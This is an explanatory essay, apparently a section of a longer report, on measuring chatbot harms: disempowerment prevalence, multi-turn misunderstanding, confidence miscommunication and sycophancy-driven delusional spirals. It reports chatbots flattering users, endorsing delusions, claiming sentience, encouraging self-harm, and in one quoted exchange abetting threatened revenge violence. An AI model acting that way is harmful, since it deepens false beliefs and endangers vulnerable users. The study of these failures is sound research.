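| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The weekly shares also do not convert directly into yearly ones. The yearly share showing signs of suicidal planning could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed them every week, to nearly 8%, if different people did each week. Attachments tend to last longer than crises, so the yearly share probably exceeds the weekly one by more for suicidal planning than for attachment.

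The first two rows describe the state people are in, and many of them would be in that state without ChatGPT. To calculate *p* from the shares, one would also need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly to these people. OpenAI instead estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses in real use by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how many bad responses remained. On test conversations, the updated model complied with OpenAI's guidelines between 91% and 97% of the time, but OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

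ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends. Multiplying that number by OpenAI's percentages from October 2025 would be a mistake, because OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, a model that critics linked to several cases of serious harm, and the mix of users may have changed. OpenAI also cautioned that its estimates could change materially.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measured something closer to *p*. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with the potential to disempower the user, and defined three kinds of potential:

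- reality distortion, where the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs about the world;
- value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot;
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions that depend on their own values, such as what to write to a partner.

They sampled 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims, so the results don't cover fraud. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential, which includes confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each occurred more than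 once in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis.

Most often, the chatbot agreed too emphatically with what the user already believed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user then built on the agreement. It seldom invented things. The most common subject was the mind of someone outside the conversation, as when Claude declared a user's partner a narcissist. If it had a reputation for reading people well, users would presumably find such a verdict more convincing, even though the chatbot had heard only one side.

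Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the potential had taken effect, which bears on *q*. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted in a way they would not stand by. Some users ended relationships over conspiracy theories the chatbot had endorsed. Others sent a message it had drafted and immediately regretted sending it. Their closer analysis of reality distortion drew on 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If the sample contained no others, the potential visibly took effect in roughly one in ten. This is a crude estimate of *q* and probably a low one, because people who act on a chatbot's advice often don't return to report what happened.

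The overall rates combine very different kinds of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% on health or on society and culture. In software development, which made up around 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. A companion app running the same model could have a far higher overall rate simply because people don't use it to write code.

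There is also some evidence of the correlation that makes averages misleading. Both the potential for distortion and signs that it had occurred were mostly more common where users were more vulnerable, more attached to the chatbot or more reliant on it. These correlations are within single conversations. The study did not follow anyone over time, so nobody can convert its rates into a risk per person. If severe reality distortion potential were spread evenly across conversations, someone who had ten a week would have about a one in three chance of encountering it within a year. It is probably concentrated among a few people who encounter it repeatedly, while most people never do.

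Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved as Claude did, 76,000 of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential. That is a big assumption, since models differ and attract different users. Anthropic adds that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

The trend over time is harder to interpret. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskier subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of it. But the people who rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide.

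More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users showed signs, often including regret, of having made value judgements or taken actions that did not fit their own values. A company that watched only its approval ratings could mistake a rise in *p* for an improvement. However, preference training need not raise *p*. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, the share of such replies changed little.

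### What the companies' own classifiers can miss

Both sets of estimates depend on classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, and rare events are hard to classify. The share that a classifier flags is

*flagged share = true share × detection rate + remaining share × false-alarm rate*

Different true rates can produce the same flagged share. A flagged share of 0.07% could mean that 0.05% of users show the signs and the classifier detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.03% of everyone else. It could also mean that 0.12% show the signs and the classifier detects half of them while wrongly flagging 0.01% of everyone else. These error rates are illustrative. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates for the prevalence estimates.

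Some failures to block harmful content are systematic. OpenAI has said that when ChatGPT let through content it should have blocked, the usual reason was that the classifier had underestimated its severity. OpenAI also notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk. Even experts do not fully agree on what counts as a bad response. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

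Sharma and colleagues published more about their classifiers' accuracy, but their checks were small. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with the model's. The two sets matched exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Coming within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since two people choosing at random would meet it 62.5% of the time. It counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement, although that error changes the headline rates. The screening model also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing detection of signs that distortion had taken effect.

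Another problem is that the rater, Claude Opus 4.5, had itself produced about an eighth of that week's conversations, and closely related Claude models had produced nearly all the rest. It may well accept the same flattering interpretations that these models produce. It also sees only the transcript, which doesn't show whether the absent partner really is abusive. Better communicative ability probably makes this worse, because a classifier can easily catch "CONFIRMED" in capital letters, but a measured, sympathetic reply that leaves the same false belief in place is harder to tell from good advice.

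Medical records provide a check independent of the companies. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 on 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that had worsened a psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

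The resemblance between Bergson and colleagues' figure and OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages is probably a coincidence, although Bergson and colleagues suggest that the figures converge. They counted patients over more than three years whose clinicians had linked a chatbot to the illness, whereas OpenAI counted everyone who showed possible signs in one week, whatever the cause. The hospital figure is also likely to be too low, because clinicians who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to record. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatric staff routinely ask about chatbot use, which would in time produce a count that doesn't rely on a company's software.

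## Misunderstanding between people and chatbots

A man with flu asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets he can take in a day. The chatbot replies that the limit for adults is eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours and adds that this is safe. He takes eight. He is also drinking a hot lemon flu remedy four times a day and does not know that it contains paracetamol. By bedtime he is well over the limit, which can damage his liver.

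The misunderstanding in this made-up exchange had four causes, although nobody tried to mislead anyone and eight tablets is the usual limit. The man didn't mention the flu remedy because he had no reason to think it mattered. The chatbot answered as if he was taking nothing else, when it could have asked. He took "This is safe" to be about his own case, although it was true only for a typical adult. And because the chatbot gave no warning about other medicines, he concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

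Psychologists and linguists use the term "common ground" for what two speakers both know or assume, and know they share. A pharmacist selling the man the tablets has more common ground with him than a chatbot does, because she can see he is ill and may have sold him the flu remedy herself. The chatbot usually has only what he types and whatever its memory feature has stored.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer more than a speaker's words state. They assume that the speaker is cooperating by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by giving as much information as the purpose requires. If a pharmacist states a maximum dose without asking about other medicines, a customer can reasonably infer that other medicines don't affect it. The inference is sound only if the pharmacist considered whether they do. A chatbot's answer has the same form whether or not anything in the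 model corresponds to having considered that question.

### Medical knowledge that does not reach the patient

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) measured what information is lost between a person's question to a chatbot and their decision. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios from a set of ten, and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care it needed. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source they liked.

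When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People working with the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In the transcripts, participants often gave the models incomplete descriptions. Sometimes a model named the right condition but the participant left it out of the final answer.

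The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models are also old now. But a 60-point gap could shrink a lot and still matter, and Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted it. A developer could therefore get excellent results on both kinds of test and still release a chatbot that doesn't help people decide whether to rest at home or call an ambulance.

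### Requests that arrive in pieces

The models in that study had an advantage over the participants' chatbots because they got the whole description at once. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, play the user. They chose tasks that a program could score, such as writing code or solving word problems, and split each request into pieces that together carried the same information. GPT-4o-mini picked which piece to reveal next. In one example, the user first says only that a friend has sold his home and asks what profit he made. The purchase price, the repair bill and the rise in value follow, one message at a time.

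The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with roughly 100 requests of each kind and ten runs per request, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models lost 39% of the score they had reached on complete requests. This figure averages the relative losses on each task, so it differs from the 28% loss implied by the fall from 90% to 65% that the paper also describes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, fell from 90.2% to 64.3% on elementary maths problems, and from 97.8% to 36.3% on turning a request into software commands.

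When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces of text into a single message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the text did little to lower scores by itself. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and the best attempt counted.

The ten runs also make it possible to separate what a model can do from how dependably it does it. For each request, the researchers calculated

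*aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores*

*unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile*

When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so scores for the same request differed by about 50 points between a good run and a bad one. A user normally has the conversation only once and can't tell whether that run was good or bad.

Most of the failures began when a model answered early. It would fill the gaps with assumptions, produce a full solution, and keep building on that solution after later messages had contradicted it. Models also used messages from the middle of the conversation less than the first and last ones. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The performance of the two reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, fell about as much as that of the others, and their replies were a third longer.

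### Results on newer models

Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team retested the same six kinds of task on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in a separate test. They kept the four tasks with clear right or wrong answers and revealed the information piece by piece in a logical order, so that disorder could not be the cause. They also tried a remedy in which a "mediator", a model guided by rules drawn from earlier failures, rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request before the chatbot answers.

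| Model | Complete request | Request in pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

GPT-5.2 did better than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini on complete requests but worse when requests came in pieces. (The paper reports 92.7% for GPT-5.2 on complete requests, but the model's four task scores average 91.1%.)

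Liu and colleagues argue that this has little to do with ability. In their analysis, a good answer requires two things, so that roughly

*chance of a good answer = chance of identifying what the user wants × chance of doing it, once identified*

On this account, GPT-5.2 worked out what the user wanted only about 53% of the time (48.5 ÷ 91.1). Otherwise, it answered a question that a more typical user might have asked. The paper describes guessing as a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasion. It also claims that larger models cannot solve the problem, because the details a user leaves out are not in the conversation.

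That last claim is right about the flu patient but doesn't fit their own experiment very well. By the last message the simulated user has supplied every detail, and models do nearly as well as usual when they get the same details in one list. The rest of the conversation, including the model's own wrong guesses, seems to hurt performance. If a mediator can reconstruct the request from the transcript, there is no obvious reason a better chatbot couldn't learn to do the same.

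Experiments that edit the transcript support this explanation, though the effects are uneven. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that performance on maths problems partly recovered when the model's earlier replies were deleted. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was almost the same when the replacement was padded to the length of the original reply, so it did not come from having less text to process.

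Some effects can be large even when the average is small. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the complete request and neutralised one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one such change improved the result, though with about six attempts per conversation, a few of these improvements may be due to chance. Most single changes made no difference, which suggests that a few bad replies cause most of the loss. The loss varied with the task and the model, and the models that did best on complete requests did not necessarily lose the least in conversation.

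The problem extends beyond these six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss in question answering, and giving the model documents to consult did not remove it. In *ToolTurns*, models used software tools over several requests and scored 2 to 16 points higher on opening requests than on second follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. The *ToolTurns* results are weaker evidence because the model that graded the follow-ups could not see the tool results from earlier requests. Scale Labs, which runs the multi-turn conversation benchmark MultiChallenge, found that Gemini models nearly doubled their score over successive generations, reaching 65.67 with Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude models improved only modestly.

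These findings all depend on simulated users. Laban and colleagues think the simulations understate the problem, since real people change their minds, misunderstand terms and give up. Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated user is also unusually passive and lets the model's wrong assumptions stand. Both are probably right, but about different people. A programmer who sees that the code does the wrong thing will object, whereas the man with flu has no way to spot the assumption that matters.

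### How sure the chatbot seems

Once a chatbot has answered, the user has to decide how far to trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's own confidence with the confidence that readers took from its words. The study measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer to a multiple-choice question. The model then wrote an explanation of that answer. Participants read the explanation but didn't see the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The 301 participants each judged answers to 40 questions, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

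One measure, calibration error, captures whether confidence matches accuracy. The researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated

*calibration error = sum over the bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|*

If readers are 90% confident in a group of answers and 55% of those answers are right, that group adds 35 points to the calibration error, weighted by its share of all answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by being too confident, and their calibration error was much larger than the models'.

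The choice of questions may exaggerate this overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who knew from experience that chatbots are usually right about such things would look overconfident on this set without being badly wrong about chatbots in general.

A second measure, less open to that objection, is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time, while people reading the explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time. The models' probabilities were therefore a fairly good guide to which answers to doubt, but very little of that information reached readers.

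*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found that a model's internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether its answer will be right, even when nobody has asked how confident it is. The model's stated confidence can also be read from its internal activity, but the two signals are nearly unrelated. This helps explain why a model's "I'm certain" can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

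In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest type gave only the answer and a degree of certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the extra text may well have been accurate, relevant and well organised.

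### Would a better communicator cause fewer misunderstandings?

One argument in AI safety is that language models should be made much better at explaining themselves, perhaps better than any human. On this view, a model can miscommunicate because it lacks articulacy or truthfulness. Articulacy is the ability to express something precisely and readably. Truthfulness is the tendency to report things accurately, which includes checking before answering and not overstating results.

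People who use coding agents, which write and run software over long sessions, complain that the agents invent jargon, call the same thing by different names, write too much, and refer to earlier work as though the reader had followed every step. One suggested cause is that the judge in training is often another model that can see the whole session, so training does little to reward an agent for repeating what a newcomer would need. This is another failure of common ground, but here the machine has context that the human lacks.

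Superhuman articulacy is supposed to help people supervise AI systems. They could supervise more capable systems if other systems clearly explained what those systems were doing. It would also take longer for people's ability to supervise to become the limiting factor. And if a model never expressed itself badly, a misleading report from it would be stronger evidence that it was being untruthful.

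Invented numbers can illustrate that third benefit. Suppose 100 of an agent's reports mislead their readers, 90 because they are badly worded and 10 because they are untruthful. A misleading report then has a 10% chance of being untruthful. If better writing fixes 81 of the badly worded reports, 9 of those and the 10 untruthful ones remain, so the chance that a misleading report is untruthful rises to about 53%.

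But this assumes that readers notice they have been misled. A muddled report invites questions, and a clear one often doesn't. If readers used to catch six of the ten untruthful reports and now catch two, each catch is more informative but four more falsehoods get through. A test of articulacy alone would not pick this up, because a clear falsehood and a clear truth can score equally well. (The same goes for false answers that a model gives because they please the user, which have a different cause.)

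The findings on length suggest that this worry applies to ordinary users too, although length is only a stand-in for fluency, which the experiment did not vary separately. In the multiple-choice tests, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. They had some reason to rely on it, since on the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They knew too little to pick out its mistakes. Weidinger and colleagues' warning about relying on a mostly accurate model applies most strongly to people in this position.

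So whether better communicators cause fewer misunderstandings depends on which skill has improved. Clearer writing should help a programmer understand what an agent did overnight, but it would not have helped the man with flu. The chatbot's answer to him was already clear and, as a general statement, true. The chatbot failed to find out what he had left unsaid, which is a separate skill from articulacy or truthfulness. A clumsier answer might even have been safer if it had prompted him to read the packet.

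### Asking, hedging and restating

The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask. Asking about everything would be unbearable, so a sensible rule would be to ask when

*chance that the missing detail changes the answer × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking*

A one-in-a-hundred chance of an overdose easily justifies asking the user a question that takes ten seconds to answer, but the same chance of a disappointing film does not.

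When Laban and colleagues used the system prompt to tell models to expect incomplete requests, scores rose by only about 1%. Training looks more promising. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five fairly small open models to hold back their answer until the request was complete, using each model's own answers to full requests as the target. It concludes that developers can largely close the gap. However, the tests used only about 100 requests per task, and the user was again simulated. More importantly, the simulated user always supplied the missing details eventually. The man with flu would never have mentioned his lemon drink unless the chatbot had asked about other medicines, so waiting for him to finish would not have been enough.

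Another obstacle is commercial. Liu and colleagues argue that users expect an immediate answer and dislike repeated questions. If so, preference training on users' ratings will tend to reward guessing. The mediator that Liu and colleagues propose avoids this conflict by rewriting the request without showing the user. It can recover details scattered through a conversation, but not details the user never gave.

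To examine the effect of accurately stated uncertainty, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. Readers' confidence then followed accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, however, because they had no better information to rely on when they doubted the model.

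The benefit might be larger outside an experiment, where people who doubt an answer can ring a pharmacist. It probably also depends on which part of the answer is marked as uncertain. If the man with flu reads "I'm not sure", he doesn't know what to check, but if he reads "provided nothing else you take contains paracetamol", he can check the ingredients of his other medicines. The internal signals described above could help with the first kind of statement, because the research that found them also improved the calibration of models' stated confidence by directly adjusting their internal activity. The second kind requires the model to identify the assumption its answer depends on.

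The third remedy is to restate earlier details. Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat all of them with each new message, which improved scores by 15 to 20%, and separately tried a single summary at the end. Both methods helped, but scores stayed below those the models achieved with complete requests. The researchers advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the chatbot for a summary of everything they have requested and paste it into a new conversation. This advice fits the finding that a model's own earlier replies can mislead it, because the new conversation omits those replies.

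Asking users to restate a chatbot's advice could also help. Doctors and nurses sometimes use a technique called teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain in their own words what they are going to do. This catches misunderstandings that asking "Do you have any questions?" tends to miss. The man with flu might well have mentioned the lemon drink if the chatbot had asked him to list everything he planned to take before bed. None of these experiments tried teach-back with a chatbot.

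## Agreement that strengthens false beliefs

Some users describe a false belief at length, and the chatbot agrees with it. This sycophancy often does little damage in a single reply, but over weeks it can contribute to a delusional spiral, in which the user and chatbot build up a false belief by confirming each other.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts two cases from press reports. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but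 their delusional spirals continued.

### Why training rewards agreement

Preference training will tend to produce sycophancy if raters prefer agreement even slightly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer agreement and how it affects them. The study looked at advice about personal conflicts, where users can't look up who is right. In these conversations, a chatbot can flatter users even while disagreeing with what they say. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong," the chatbot may tell her what she hoped to hear, that she did nothing wrong.

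The researchers first counted how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which the writer asked whether they were in the wrong and other users judged that they were, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often (by 47 percentage points, if the labels on the paper's chart are taken literally). On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

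That last figure covers only replies that explicitly endorsed or criticised the act, which for the typical model were 1,432 of 6,560. Models therefore explicitly approved of roughly one harmful act in ten. Many of the other replies may have approved by implication, for instance by offering practical tips without comment.

Two experiments with 1,604 people then measured the effect on users. In the first, participants imagined themselves as the narrator of a dispute in which the forum had blamed the narrator, and read either a flattering or a critical reply from an AI system. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the sycophantic groups rated themselves more in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one point in the second.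 They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

Both groups received responses from an AI system, so the difference could come from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves, criticism lowering it, or both. The experiments also measured only people's stated intentions immediately afterwards. Still, one short conversation shifted how people judged a quarrel from their own lives, and controlling for personality and attitudes to AI barely changed the result.

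Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings rewards agreement. The link between ratings and agreement isn't inevitable, since one of Anthropic's preference models, in the test described earlier, did little to favour disempowering replies. But it can make a model more sycophantic than its developer intended. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after acknowledging that it had made the model excessively sycophantic. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the same month OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over from one chat to the next.

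### What warmth does to accuracy

Developers can also produce sycophancy while training for another trait, such as warmth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, then asked the original and warmer versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

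The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which fits the worst conditions better than the average.) When the user added a false belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The gap between the warm and original models was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user said they were feeling sad.

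Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers checked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style changed very differently from the warm ones, with results ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Instructing models to be warm through a system prompt also raised errors, though less consistently.

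These models are fairly old, and a company with more resources might be able to train for both warmth and accuracy. But the result is the most direct evidence so far that expressing empathy, one communicative ability, can make a model agree with false beliefs more often. A developer could also miss the problem, because scores on the usual capability tests barely changed.

### What ten agreements are worth

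Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a pattern she has noticed in the prime numbers is a real discovery. She describes it to a chatbot, which agrees that she is onto something. How far this should move her depends on how much more readily the chatbot would agree if she were right:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)*

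She starts at odds of 1 to 99. If she treats each agreement as twice as likely when the belief is true as when it is false, one agreement raises the odds to 2 to 99, or about 2%. Five raise them to 32 to 99, or 24%, and ten to 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. But if the chatbot agrees whether or not the belief is true, the fraction in the formula is 1, and she should stay at 1% however many times it agrees. Even if her arithmetic is correct, her conclusion can be badly wrong because she assumes the chatbot is more likely to agree when the belief is true.

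A partly sycophantic chatbot is harder to judge because she can't tell which of its agreements are automatic. Suppose it agrees automatically half the time and otherwise assesses the idea, approving of 80% of true ideas and 40% of false ones. Overall, it agrees with 90% of true ideas and 70% of false ones. Each agreement should then multiply her odds that the idea is true by about 1.3, and ten agreements should raise her confidence to 11%.

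Even 11% is probably too high, because that calculation treats the ten replies as independent. A chatbot produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, including the user's statement of her belief. The model affirms the belief and adds something, perhaps a name for the theory or a comparison with a famous mathematician. The next reply builds on both the user's statement and the model's response. The user works on what the chatbot added and returns with more. By the tenth round, the chatbot is largely agreeing with its own earlier replies, much as the models in the multi-turn experiments kept building on their own early guesses. If the product has a memory, the belief may carry over into a new conversation.

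Chandra and colleagues modelled this loop formally to find out whether a spiral requires faulty reasoning by the user. A simulated user begins undecided between a true and a false answer. In each round she states an opinion, choosing the false one with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. Some of the time it reports one at random. The rest of the time it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. She then updates her confidence by the rules of probability, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

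With these numbers, each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5, so 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth make her 99% sure of the falsehood. The researchers called this a catastrophic spiral and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and they happened in half of conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that made things up at random did less damage, because its inventions did not depend on her opinions.

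Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. When the chatbot has two true facts to choose from, at least one supports the falsehood in 64% of rounds, and a sycophantic chatbot can pick that one. These figures imply that if it always picks a fact supporting what the user just said when one is available, there is a threshold at about 71% confidence in the falsehood. Above it, she states the falsehood so often that the next true fact she hears is more likely to mislead her than to correct her.

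Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She spiralled far less often than a user without this knowledge, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, she detected the sycophancy. Selected truths made her spiral more often than fabrications did, presumably because they are harder to recognise as flattery.

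Among the title's "ideal Bayesians," the user who spirals half the time reasons flawlessly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The large effects in the simulations come from this mistake. Probability theory limits the risk for the informed user, who correctly understands the chatbot's strategy. If she starts from even odds, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. For a popular product, 1% of users would still be a great many people.

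The simulated user also gets all her evidence from one chatbot, with no friends or other sources to consult. The model therefore shows that sycophancy is enough to produce a spiral under these conditions. It can't show how often real people face those conditions, though someone who has stopped talking to everyone except a chatbot comes close.

### Nineteen people's conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined chat logs from 19 users who had reported psychological harm. They obtained many of the logs through the Human Line Project, a support group, and others through journalists. Brooks helped put the researchers in touch with participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

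They drew up 28 categories of message by reading the logs, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply them to every message. These are some of the average rates across participants:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages |
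| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages |

In one log, a chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sycophancy that includes summarizing what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does.

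The labels are also rough. In a sample checked by hand, most human raters rejected Gemini's label for about a third of the messages it had flagged. For grand significance, they rejected 9 out of 13.

The logs also show how chatbots responded when users expressed thoughts of self-harm or violence. The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Within the next few messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures, 33.3% and 17%, for how often it encouraged or facilitated violence. In one exchange, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened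 to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

These percentages come from very few people. Only three participants sent five or more messages about suicide, and only two did so about violence. The labels for the chatbot's harmful replies were also among the least accurate, since human raters confirmed just three in ten of those they checked. The exchange about the girlfriend is alarming on its own, but 9.9% and 33.3% are not reliable estimates of how often chatbots fail people in crisis.

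A self-selected sample of 19 can show that such conversations happen, what they look like and which messages tend to follow which, but not how common they are. The company estimates covered earlier are a better guide to that. Every log contains delusions because the researchers left out those without signs of them. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group, and thousands of other people may have received just as much flattery from GPT-4o without coming to harm.

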